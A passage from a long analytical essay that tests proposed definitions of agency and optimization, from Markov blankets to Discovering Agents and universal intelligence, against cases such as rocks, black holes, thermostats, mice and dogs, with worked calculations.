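Earlier versions of the free energy principle made stronger claims. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) divides one version into six steps and finds that three fail. It also shows that a system can satisfy either of two definitions of the blanket in this literature without satisfying the other. Later versions avoid the main criticism by attributing beliefs to the most likely internal states instead of the actual ones.

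A definition of agency also needs goals, and the theory requires very little for a thing to have them. Friston and colleagues treat a sensory history as less preferred if it is improbable for that kind of thing, so a thing "prefers" whatever usually happens to it. A rock on a beach that usually gets wet twice a day would therefore "prefer" to get wet twice a day. This resembles Shah's utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does.

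### Whether a rock has an inside

In the 2024 discussion that produced the black hole test, edbs described an agent as a lasting Markov blanket and argued that a rock doesn't qualify because it is all blanket and has no interior. When someone presses on a rock, the whole rock moves and presses back. Cutting off its outer layer leaves a smaller rock, whereas removing the outer layer of a living thing usually kills it. A cubic metre of air fails for the opposite reason, since it has plenty of interior but disperses immediately. The commenter who proposed the test replied that the rock's surface can be treated as a blanket, because the inside is independent of the outside given the surface.

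A small calculation supports the commenter. Suppose the temperature outside a rock has a correlation of 0.8 with the temperature of its surface, which in turn has a correlation of 0.8 with the temperature inside. If heat reaches the inside only through the surface, the correlation between outside and inside is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The *partial correlation*, which is what remains for someone who knows the surface temperature, is

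(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.

For temperatures that follow a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero means independence, so the rock meets the bare condition.

By this definition, the rock has a "belief" about the outside temperature. When its surface is one standard deviation warmer than usual, the most likely inside temperature is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The best estimate of the outside temperature is also 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.6. Anyone who knew the most likely inside temperature could therefore work out the estimate for the outside, which is all the third step requires.

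What edbs said about pressing is true of a perfectly rigid rock, whose inside can't move independently of its surface. But rigidity makes the blanket condition trivially true rather than false, because anyone who knows where the surface is also knows where the inside is. To exclude the rock, edbs needs a further condition, that the inside can vary while the surface stays the same. The temperature inside an ordinary rock meets that condition too. In the example, the surface accounts for 64% of the variation in temperature inside, and the other 36% can occur while the surface temperature stays the same. The middle of a cubic metre of granite also takes roughly a day to catch up with a change at the surface, so the change doesn't immediately happen everywhere.

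This delay affects how the tester should define the blanket. The temperature inside the rock depends partly on yesterday's surface temperature, which can't be inferred from today's. Conditioning on today's surface temperature alone therefore leaves some correlation between the inside and the weather, while conditioning on a full record of the surface removes it. Friston and colleagues use histories rather than momentary states, which makes it easier for the rock to pass.

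edbs also argued that anything that lasts in a changing world must observe its surroundings and steer away from states that would destroy it. Rocks do neither, yet they outlast animals. edbs accepted that becoming very hard is another way to persist, but thought that anything that does so stops being an agent. This is reasonable, but it makes an agent something that *works* to keep its boundary, and a Markov blanket alone doesn't show whether a system is doing that work.

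### The black hole

In classical physics, whatever crosses a black hole's horizon affects the inside, but nothing inside affects the horizon or anything beyond it. The hole's pull on distant objects depends on the matter that fell in, not on what happens to that matter afterwards. The hole therefore has sensory states but no active states. Friston and colleagues call such a thing *inert*, and say that nobody could observe whether the interior of a black hole minimises free energy.

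Whether the horizon is a Markov blanket depends on what the tester records. Suppose someone seals a left and a right glove of equal mass in identical boxes, shuffles the boxes and throws one into a black hole. The hole's mass, charge and spin don't show which glove fell in. Even given those three numbers, the glove inside and the glove outside are perfectly correlated, so the numbers are not a blanket. A record of everything that crossed the horizon would be one, at least classically. If Hawking radiation turns out to carry information about the inside, a black hole would also have something like active states, though a solar-mass black hole would take far longer than the present age of the universe to emit much of that information.

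A bacterium's boundary also keeps its chemistry within limits, and *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* starts from the observation that living creatures keep returning to similar states. A black hole has no such set point, because its temperature is proportional to 1/M. In a large bath of radiation at a constant temperature, let M₀ be the mass at which the hole absorbs as much as it emits. Its mass then changes at a rate proportional to

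(M/M₀)² − (M₀/M)².

The first term is absorption, which grows with the area of the horizon. The second is emission, which falls as the hole gets heavier because the drop in temperature outweighs the larger area. For a hole 1% heavier than M₀, the result is about +0.04 and the hole keeps growing, while for one 1% lighter, the result is about −0.04 and the hole keeps shrinking. With today's background radiation, M₀ is about 60% of the Moon's mass, so every black hole that astronomers have identified is far above it.

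In a small enough sealed box, the balance between a black hole and the radiation around it becomes stable, because when the hole absorbs some radiation, the remaining radiation cools even faster than the hole does. But a stable balance doesn't require regulation, since two cups of tea in a closed cupboard also reach one without regulating anything.

The commenter guessed that edbs's account would include the black hole because what is inside a hole doesn't correspond one-to-one with what enters it. edbs speculated that a black hole is an agent in the same sense as the whole universe, with only internal actions. edbs suggested that the universe minimises free energy because it obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that a black hole is so powerful that it needs no protection from its environment.

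This mixes two kinds of free energy. Variational free energy depends on beliefs about an outside, and the universe as a whole has no outside. "Internal actions" also conflict with the usual definition of active states, which carry influence from the inside to the outside. If internal changes counted as actions, a sealed vacuum flask containing a chemical reaction would be an agent.

### Active, inert and strange things

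Friston and colleagues think that requiring active states prevents their theory from implying panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. The requirement excludes the black hole but probably not the rock. The rock can be treated as a set of layers in which heat passes only between neighbours. The outermost layer responds to the air and the second layer, but not directly to the deep interior, so it meets the definition of a sensory state. The second layer responds to the outermost layer and the interior, but not directly to the air, so it meets the definition of an active state. Friston and colleagues divide a living cell in a similar way, with the membrane as its sensory states and the protein filaments underneath as its active states.

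They call an active thing *conservative* if its random fluctuations are negligible, and say that all large objects are arguably conservative. Conservative things look as if they behave purposefully, in the sense of the fifth step, and the layered rock seems to be conservative.

Their last category, *strange* things, is much narrower. A strange thing is a conservative thing whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. Its internal states can therefore respond to its own actions only through their effects on its senses, so it has to infer what it is doing. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange things may be the right model for agents. They accept that this leads to an odd description of a fish, which on their view believes that the water carries it towards food and doesn't know that it is swimming.

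The rock is not strange, because heat flows both ways between neighbouring layers, and any layer that the interior influences also influences the interior. Relabelling the layers does not avoid this, because sensory states must influence the interior without the interior influencing them.

A thermostat seems to qualify as a strange thing if it turns a heater up in proportion to how cold its thermometer is. The thermometer is the sensory state, the control circuit is internal, the heater is active and the room is external. The heater affects the circuit only by warming the room and then the thermometer, as the definition requires. Friston and colleagues, however, compare thermostats to conservative things and associate strange things with planning. An ordinary on/off thermostat would probably fail on a technicality, because the definition requires different sensory histories to produce different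 internal histories, and 15° and 16° put its switch in the same position.

The dog fits the strange category only roughly. Its muscles warm its blood, which warms its brain, so its active states influence its internal states by a route other than the senses. Calling the blood a sensory state doesn't help, because the brain warms the blood too. Real thermostats have a similar problem, since the electronics slightly warm the thermometer. A tester who wants to keep the dog in the category has to decide which influences are small enough to ignore. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) reports a way to measure how far a system departs from a strict blanket, which would at least let the tester set a numerical threshold.

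### Blankets in models and in the world

The rock's passing is a problem for using a Markov blanket to define agency, but not for the free energy principle itself, which is a theory of things in general. *On Bayesian Mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and that the exceptions are mostly small systems with few variables. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) claims, slightly more narrowly, that anything at *nonequilibrium steady state* can be described as performing a basic kind of inference. Such a system keeps its overall pattern while energy or matter flows through it, as a living cell does and a cold rock doesn't. That requirement might have excluded the rock, but the 2022 version drops it.

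A deeper objection is that a Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary. In a simple weather model, today's weather is a Markov blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, because once today's is known, yesterday's gives no further information about tomorrow's. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the term "Pearl blankets" for blankets that are tools for working with a model, and "Friston blankets" for those that are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They warn against using the first to draw conclusions about the second. The calculation with correlations of 0.8 shows only that the rock has a Pearl blanket.

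Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but prefer a continuum between the two interpretations to a sharp division. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, is more critical of the distinction. Even if the distinction isn't sharp, it is useful in a test of agency because the tester then has to say what physically maintains the boundary. Ordinary chemical bonds maintain the rock's boundary.

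Blankets can also fail on the positive controls. A blanket around a fixed set of molecules suits a rock better than a bacterium, because a bacterium constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists this among several criticisms, including that many interesting systems seem to have many different blankets. It attributes much of the trouble to the assumption that blankets are static and proposes blankets that move and can disappear. This helps with the bacterium, but the method is meant to identify objects of all kinds, so detecting an object this way would not show that it is an agent.

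### Scrambling a system's information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask a more demanding question, which is whether a system's information about its surroundings helps it to persist. They imagine scrambling that information and observing how much worse the system does. In their main version, the value of the information is

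ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual),

where S is the entropy of the system's state after a chosen time. They use entropy because the arrangements in which a system still works are usually rare. One estimate they cite is that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^(46,000,000) times as many possible arrangements as living ones.

Rocks score very low, because swapping them between fields barely changes how many crumble to dust within a year. Hurricanes also score low over an hour, as long as the swap puts them over other warm seas. Birds that hide food score high over a year, because a bird in an unfamiliar forest can't find its stores and is more likely to starve.

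Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate a simple food-seeker that starts in the middle of a row of five places. It has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information, which identify the place with the food. It can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Only 1.37 bits affect its survival, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these *semantic information*. Scrambling all the information it has about the food raises its entropy by 22.1 bits after five time steps. They suggest treating autonomous agency as a matter of degree, with more semantic information making a system more of an agent, but leave open which of their measures is best for finding agents.

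This choice matters because a block of salt can score as high as a bird. Suppose a population is half salt blocks in a desert and half ice blocks in the Arctic Ocean. A block's material carries one bit of information about where it is. If someone reassigns the blocks to the two places at random, half of the salt dissolves and half of the ice melts, so the information is very valuable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that testers could choose the starting population that maximizes this value, which would make such false positives more likely.

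The framework has a second measure that avoids the problem. Scrambling what a system has at the start tests its *stored* information, while scrambling what it picks up later tests its *observed* information. Ice in this population is always in the Arctic, so an ice block picks up nothing new about where it is, and its observed information has no value. A bacterium swimming towards food keeps measuring which way the food lies, and it is more likely to starve if its measurements stop matching the real direction. The framework also allows for mistakes, because a mutant that senses food and swims away from it has information of negative value.

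The black hole example shows a problem with using entropy to measure persistence. Suppose half of a population of black holes have 20 solar masses and sit in gas that adds 10% to their mass, while the rest have 10 solar masses and no gas. Entropy grows with the square of the mass, so scrambling who gets the gas lowers the average entropy, and the information is worth about −2.4 × 10⁷⁸ bits. The food-seeker's 22.1 bits are far smaller in magnitude, although no black hole is any closer to ceasing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system is still in a set of viable states. If "viable" means "still a black hole", scrambling doesn't change that probability, so the information is worth zero.

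The table uses that alternative measure and observed information.

| Case | Effect of scrambling what it picks up | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a field, one year | it crumbles at about the same rate | close to zero |
| Black hole, a billion years | it remains a black hole | zero |
| Thermostat on a wall, one winter | the room gets too hot or cold, but the thermostat survives | close to zero |
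| Boiler with a frost sensor, one winter | it stays off on freezing nights and its pipes burst | positive |
| Bacterium seeking food, several days | it misses food and starves more often | positive |
| Dog, one month | it can't find its bowl or avoid traffic | positive |

The two thermostats differ only in whether the temperature they control affects their own survival. This resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent's activity help keep its own processes going. Observed information is the better measure, as the dog example shows. If someone swapped pet dogs between good homes, their stored knowledge of where the bowl is would be useless, but most would find the new bowl within a day.

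There are still false negatives. If a person reads a map to reach a burning house and rescue a child, the information lowers their own chance of survival, so its value is negative. A chess program's information about the board doesn't help keep the program running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue correctly that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving other goals, but an agent's information can serve those goals without helping it survive. A sceptic in the 2024 discussion raised a related objection to edbs, using the example of a species of bacterium that evolves in perfectly uniform surroundings and loses all its senses. It would still regulate its chemistry and reproduce, but its information about the outside would have no value.

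### Patterns whose parts support one another

A boundary between two fixed sets of variables can't follow a thing that moves. The standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally, occupying different cells as it goes. Methods that identify structures one moment at a time have to match them across moments afterwards, which becomes ambiguous when two gliders collide. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that the Markov blanket in an influential 2013 paper by Friston has the same problem.

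Biehl's solution is to look for whole patterns in space and time. A pattern counts as an *entity* if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To check this, divide the pattern into parts and calculate

log₂ [p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)].

Repeat this for every possible division and keep the lowest result. If it is above zero, the pattern is an entity.

Suppose a soap bubble occupies a certain spot with probability 1 in 1,000, and half-bubbles never occur. Dividing the bubble into halves gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Dividing the bubble from an unrelated coin that shows heads gives log₂ 1, or 0, so the two together are not an entity. Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles are entities but not agents. Rocks would presumably be entities too, since part of a rock makes the rest more probable, both now and a minute later. So would a black hole, because one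 side of its horizon makes the other more probable.

Biehl argues that a definition of entities must not rule out any property of a known agent. If one agent is green, a definition that makes all entities blue is wrong. Entities must therefore be able to extend through space and time, to occupy different places at different times, and to vary from one possible history to another. A fixed set of variables can't meet all these requirements, even if its values change.

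An agent also has to act and perceive, and Biehl tentatively defines both. An entity acts at a given moment if the same surroundings could have contained a different entity whose next state would be different. In that case, the surroundings don't determine what the entity does next. An entity perceives if different surroundings lead entities with the same past to different next states.

Under these definitions, even simple objects count as acting and perceiving. A rock with a hidden crack acts when it splits, because an uncracked rock in the same surroundings could have stayed whole. It perceives the difference between sun and frost because they affect it differently. A black hole also acts, since two holes that are identical from outside can differ inside at the next moment. This gives edbs's "internal actions" an exact meaning, though the vacuum flask also has internal actions in this sense.

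The thesis calculates entities only for two very simple systems, each with two variables and three time steps, because checking every division of a larger pattern takes too much computation. Even in these systems, Biehl reports some counterintuitive entities and one action that seems to cast doubt on the motivation for the definition. The cracked rock and the black hole meet every condition the thesis defines. Biehl also requires an agent to pursue goals, but the thesis doesn't define what that means.

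## Definitions based on adapting when consequences change

Some theorists count a system as an agent only if it would act differently once its actions had different results. A dog meets this condition when a locked gate blocks its usual path to its water bowl and it soon takes another path. A cracked rock that splits in a frost doesn't meet it, because the rock would split in the same way whatever effects splitting had.

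Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently. Ramana Kumar, the second author, also proposed the example of a black hole in a galaxy that posed a problem for Flint's definition of optimization. The paper starts from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost, because it chooses the price for the effect it expects.

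### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure and illustrate it with a mouse. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice on the ground, it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

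pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The tester now changes how the world responds to the mouse.

| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
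| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The size of the change matters, as it does for pushes to a ball in a valley. If q falls only to 0.6, going right still gives the better chance, 0.55, so a perfectly good agent keeps its policy.

The mouse also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the trial many times under the new conditions, so that the mouse can learn, and measuring its behaviour once it has stabilised. Pushing the mouse in a single trial would not test whether it adapts, because it would have no chance to do so.

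The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, the rule that connects it to whatever influences it. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take any two items in the model, hold everything else fixed, and change the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Changing the ice or the location of the cheese can change the mouse's policy, so both get an arrow to the policy.
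2. Find out which of these arrows point from something the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position is only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese passes this check.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that it ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. If its policy still responds to where the cheese is, reject the arrow, because the response can't be for the sake of getting the cheese.
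4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable it points to a decision and the variable it comes from a goal. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the procedure correctly labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as a goal. In a row of three falling dominoes, changing how the second one falls doesn't change the rule for the first or the third, so there are no arrows between mechanisms and the procedure finds no agents.

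Unlike Flint's definition, this one picks out the agent within a larger system. If sheep started to follow dogs instead of running away, a sheepdog could learn to lead them into the pen, but the pen would stay where it was. The definition therefore counts the dog's movements, but not the pen's position, as a decision.

### Rocks and black holes

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as well as any plug. Kenton and colleagues use this case to distinguish accidental success from agency. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not grow to fit it, so the rock is not an agent.

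Kenton and colleagues also use the rock against Orseau and colleagues, who compare descriptions of what a system does and so might mistake an accident for a purpose. This criticism is weak for a rock, since "it stays put" is shorter than any description that mentions the flow of water. It would be stronger for something complicated that happened to suit a purpose. Kenton and colleagues have a better point about simple choices. A single choice between left and right has a very short description, so compression can't show that a goal lies behind it. The mouse can still change its choice when the ice changes, though.

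A black hole is harder to test because its behaviour does change with the consequences. Suppose its action is its pull on the surrounding gas, and a nearby star heats the gas so that less falls in. The hole then gains less mass, so its later pull is weaker than it would have been. If the model includes the hole's mass, the policy is the rule that connects mass to pull. That rule is still the law of gravity, so the policy hasn't changed. But if the tester leaves out the mass and treats the strength of the pull as the policy, the hole seems to adapt.

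The third step excludes the black hole. Suppose a machine fires gas into the hole at a rate the tester sets, so the hole's pull doesn't affect how much arrives. If the tester raises the rate, the hole still gets heavier and its pull still gets stronger. The pull's effects therefore aren't what cause it to strengthen.

### Animals and people

The same step, applied strictly, also excludes some animals. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did, and most of them developed habits such as turning in circles. Their behaviour responded to the food but had no effect on it, so the procedure would reject the arrow from food to behaviour. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents never change their policy without a reason, which is untrue of pigeons and probably of people.

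A tester could use what psychologists call a yoked control. One pigeon gets food for pecking a key on the left, and a second gets the same food at the same times whatever it does. The first learns to peck on the left, while the second has no reason to settle on that key. A black hole shows no such difference, because a tonne of gas adds the same mass whether the hole's pull or a machine brought it in. The test therefore counts the pigeon as an agent and still excludes the black hole.

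The procedure makes other errors on two of the paper's own examples. In the first, one person's choice affects only a second person's reward, and the second person's choice affects the first person's reward. For example, a parent might reward a child for tidying up. The reward gets the room tidied only because the child's policy adapts to the parent's habits. The procedure holds the child's policy fixed while testing the parent, so the parent has no reason to adapt and doesn't count as an agent. In the second example, a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure merges them into a single agent.

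Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, one of which excludes both of these examples. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the procedure tests for. The proof uses this assumption to rule out false positives, so the proof can't settle whether a doubtful case such as a thermostat is an agent.

The number of agents also depends on how much detail the model includes. In one common kind of learning program, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The procedure finds two agents here, because the actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model that leaves out the critic is also accurate, but the procedure finds only one agent in it.

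### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. When the room is cold, an ordinary thermostat turns the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat's sensor registers the falling temperature, but the device has no mechanism for changing its rule in response. By this definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

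They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Suppose a program learns the mouse's task while the cheese is usually on the right. Training produces a policy of always going right, which the engineers then freeze so that it can't learn any more. The frozen policy gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is later usually on the left, the policy still goes right, and its success rate falls to 30%. Training it again would bring the rate back to 70%. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally isn't.

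Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a system's behaviour serves a goal. A trained policy may pursue a goal very effectively in the world it was trained for, and anyone worried about its effects would want to know that.

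### Bottle caps and doorsteps

The clause about creation seems to make many more objects count as agents, though Kenton and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. If water escaped through the bottom of bottles instead of the top, designers would put the seal at the bottom, so a bottle cap together with its designer adapts when the consequences change. Similarly, someone who picks up a rock to hold a door open would pick a heavier one for a heavier door, so the rock and the person who chose it together count as an agent. The rock in the pipe counts if a plumber chose it, but an identical rock that rolled in by chance doesn't.

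The formal model supports this inference. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a real decision but includes the things it directly affects, the procedure labels those things as decisions. Suppose a model includes the weights of the door and of the rock used as a doorstop, but not the person. Changing the door changes which rock ends up beside it, so the procedure would treat the rock's weight as a decision.

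These verdicts are less absurd than they sound, because both systems contain a person, and any system that includes a person contains an agent. But for the same reason, we can't learn anything about the rock from them. A tester can find out which part adapts by replacing one part at a time. The person can still respond to a heavier door if the rock is replaced with a brick, but nothing responds if the person is replaced with a machine that always picks the same rock. By the same test, the agency in a system made up of a thermostat and its designers belongs to the designers, so the creation clause is a poor reason to call the thermostat an agent.

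A training program changes a policy without a person choosing each change, and natural selection does something similar for living things. If a different chemical became poisonous, natural selection would tend over many generations to favour livers that could break it down. If healthy livers stopped helping people to earn money, but had the same effect on survival and reproduction, livers would not change. The liver and natural selection together therefore adapt for the sake of survival and reproduction, but not income. In this respect, the definition improves on those that count a liver as an optimizer for its owner's bank balance.

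A black hole appears to have no creation process of this kind, because a star collapses regardless of what the resulting hole will do. The physicist Lee Smolin has speculated that black holes give rise to new universes with slightly different physical constants, so that universes that produce more black holes have more descendants. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it were true, a black hole might count as an agent when considered together with that process, just as a liver does when considered together with natural selection.

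### Adapting without help from the creator

A 2025 paper from IBM keeps the emphasis on adaptation and drops the creation clause. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe what they call *functional agency*. A system has it if it meets three conditions:

- It can use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective.
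- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it can adapt its behaviour so that it does at least as well as before.

A thermostat meets the first condition in the simplest way, by reacting to the current temperature, but fails the other two. Objects that succeed completely by accident, like the rock in the pipe, also fail. A robotic gripper passes if it learns to compensate when one of its fingers responds less well than before. These conditions concern a system's choice of means, so a system can pass even if somebody else chooses its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that an agent have norms of its own.

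Miehling and colleagues grade each condition by degree, and their grades complicate the case of the frozen policy. They describe a large language model as adapting to the conversation so far without changing its internal parameters. The program with the mouse's task could do the same if its input included the results of earlier trials. After missing the cheese several times on the right, it could try the left, even though the engineers had frozen every number in it. Its policy has changed if "policy" means how the program acts in the next trial, but not if it means the full rule that maps everything that has happened so far to the next action. The first meaning is better for this test, because a tester who used the second for everything could argue that even a person never changes policy.

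The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. It also describes action as a primary way of learning. A frozen policy without a memory of earlier trials has lost the ability to learn from action, which a sleeping person still has.

Judging a system without considering its creator brings back a false positive, the homeostat, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the centre of its range. When a needle strayed too far, its unit kept switching among a random set of settings until the needles settled. The machine could recover even after Ashby reversed one of its connections. A thermostat fails a very similar test when somebody alters the heater. The homeostat clearly adapts to changed consequences,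 but it does so by trying settings at random, and many people would hesitate to call it an agent. It would probably fail Miehling and colleagues' second condition, because nothing in it represents how its settings relate to their results. However, testing that condition requires looking inside the system.

False negatives also occur. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. Where there are bright lights inland, many crawl the wrong way and die. The hatchling doesn't adapt when the consequences of following the light change, so its crawl counts as an agent's action only when the hatchling is considered together with natural selection. But most people would say the turtle is trying to reach the sea and making a mistake.

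### Optimization plus learning

A review of Flint's essay reaches a similar idea by adding something to optimization. The essay places optimizing systems between AI systems in general, such as a face-recognition program, and goal-directed agents. Its example of the middle group is a tree. The reviewer objects that a tree is not an AI system, and asks for an example of one that optimizes without being an agent.

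The reviewer defines agency as optimization plus learning. An optimizer can steer one universe towards an outcome, while an agent can do this in any universe in a class, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

The reviewer is probably Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents. The review mentions recent work on defining learning without treating the learner as separate from the physical world. This fits the research on "infra-Bayesian physicalism" that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, which Kosoy discusses in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

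In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, the philosopher Räz (2016) makes the related argument that agency requires control and that systems acquire control by learning. The second step is doubtful, because a thermostat controls a room's temperature without having learned to. Räz could answer that the control belongs to the designers, who did learn, but this answer would have the same problem as the creation clause.

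The proposal, which may be Kosoy's, also has trouble with thermostats. A thermostat can keep a room at 20° in sun, rain or snow without knowing the weather in advance, so it succeeds in a whole class of worlds. It doesn't need to learn, because the same response to a cold room works in all of them. To test for learning, the class has to include worlds in which the same observation calls for different actions. Two worlds would be enough, one with a normal heater and one with a heater that cools the room. A thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature must fail in one of them, while a person can try the switch, see what happens and act accordingly.

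The reviewer adds learning for a practical reason. Without it, a theory of "optimization risks" would also cover runaway global warming, a vacuum bubble set off by a particle accelerator, and pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection. The reviewer argues that these dangers need very different solutions from the dangers posed by AI, and that people can't look for the right solutions until they know which systems they are dealing with.

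Learning distinguishes AI from two of these examples quite well. A vacuum bubble would expand in the same way whatever people did, and warming doesn't adapt when countries cut their emissions. A safeguard against either only has to handle a fixed process, whereas a system that learns may find a way around a safeguard that worked at first.

Bacteria are a less convincing example. A single bacterium can't work out how to survive an unfamiliar antibiotic, but a population can evolve resistance to one its ancestors never met. Over many generations, natural selection lets the population succeed in worlds that nobody could have specified in advance. The reviewer can exclude the individual bacterium, but needs an account of learning that leaves out natural selection to exclude the population.

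### Universal intelligence

A system that doesn't know which world it is in needs numerical values for outcomes, not just a ranking. An online commenter gives the example of five states, ranked from A (the worst) to E (the best). One action has a 30% chance of leading to B and a 70% chance of leading to D. Another has a 40% chance of leading to A and a 60% chance of leading to E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an average value of 2.4, but if E is worth slightly more, the second action is better. The commenter suggests that this need for numerical values is the main difference between agency and optimization.

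The reviewer cites a definition of intelligence that uses such values. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a system's *universal intelligence* by its average success across all environments that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, for a system with policy π in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments get much more weight than complicated ones.

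A toy version with three environments shows how this applies to a rock. The first rewards staying still and has a weight of 0.5, the second rewards moving left and has a weight of 0.25, and the third rewards moving right and has a weight of 0.125. An adaptive system loses a tenth of the reward while trying each option to find out which one is rewarded. A restless learner does as well as the adaptive system in the second and third environments but can't stay still.

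| System | Reward for staying still | For moving left | For moving right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marble that always rolls left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Restless learner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

The adaptive system scores highest, as it should. But the rock gets more than half of the maximum score of 0.875 and scores higher than the restless learner, which succeeds in twice as many environments. Any cut-off that counts the restless learner as an agent therefore also counts the rock. The rock also scores higher than the marble, although neither adapts. An adaptive system would score lower than the rock if it earned less than about 0.57 in each environment.

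The rock's score comes from the weight on one environment that rewards what rocks do. With equal weights, the rock would average 0.33, the restless learner 0.6 and the adaptive system 0.9. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. If another language took three bits to describe the first environment, one bit for the second and two for the third, the rock's score would fall to 0.125, while the adaptive system's would stay at 0.79. A tester can therefore learn more by changing the weights than by calculating one score, because the score of a system that relies on one favourable environment will rise and fall with that environment's weight.

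Legg and Hutter's full measure covers far more than three environments, so a rock would be less likely to do well by luck. It would still collect the full reward in every environment that rewards staying still, including some of the simplest. This matters more for a definition of agency, which has to give a reason for excluding the rock altogether, than for a measure of intelligence, which only has to score the rock below a capable learner.

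Scoring each system by its worst result instead of its average would do that in the toy case, since the rock gets 0 and the adaptive system 0.9. It doesn't work across all possible environments, because some give no reward whatever a system does. Others contain what the reviewer calls traps, mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose a fatal drop is behind the left door in one world and behind the right door in another, with no clue to which world you are in. A person who has to go through one of the doors can't learn which is safe in time, so their worst result is 0, the same as for a rock that rolls through the left one.

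## Definitions that require internal goals or planning

Universal intelligence measures only results, so a rock gets the full reward for staying still. A definition can instead require a process inside the system, such as planning towards a goal.

In the same 2020 discussion, the reader who asked Flint about the galaxy and the rock in a box suggested defining optimization by the computation a system performs. The reader appears to have been the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who posted as ricraz. Ngo argued that a tester can't usefully measure the size of a perturbation without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing. Flicking an off switch, for example, is a tiny physical change, but it can stop a powerful AI from optimizing anything. Ngo first defined an optimizer as something that "does planning via abstraction towards some goal". Ngo expected to have to broaden this,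 since it excludes evolution, but preferred a vague definition that was roughly right to a precise one that was wrong.

Flint's framework is based only on behaviour, so it leaves out what a system is trying to do. In the discussion, Rohin Shah described this as a drawback.

### What planning would explain

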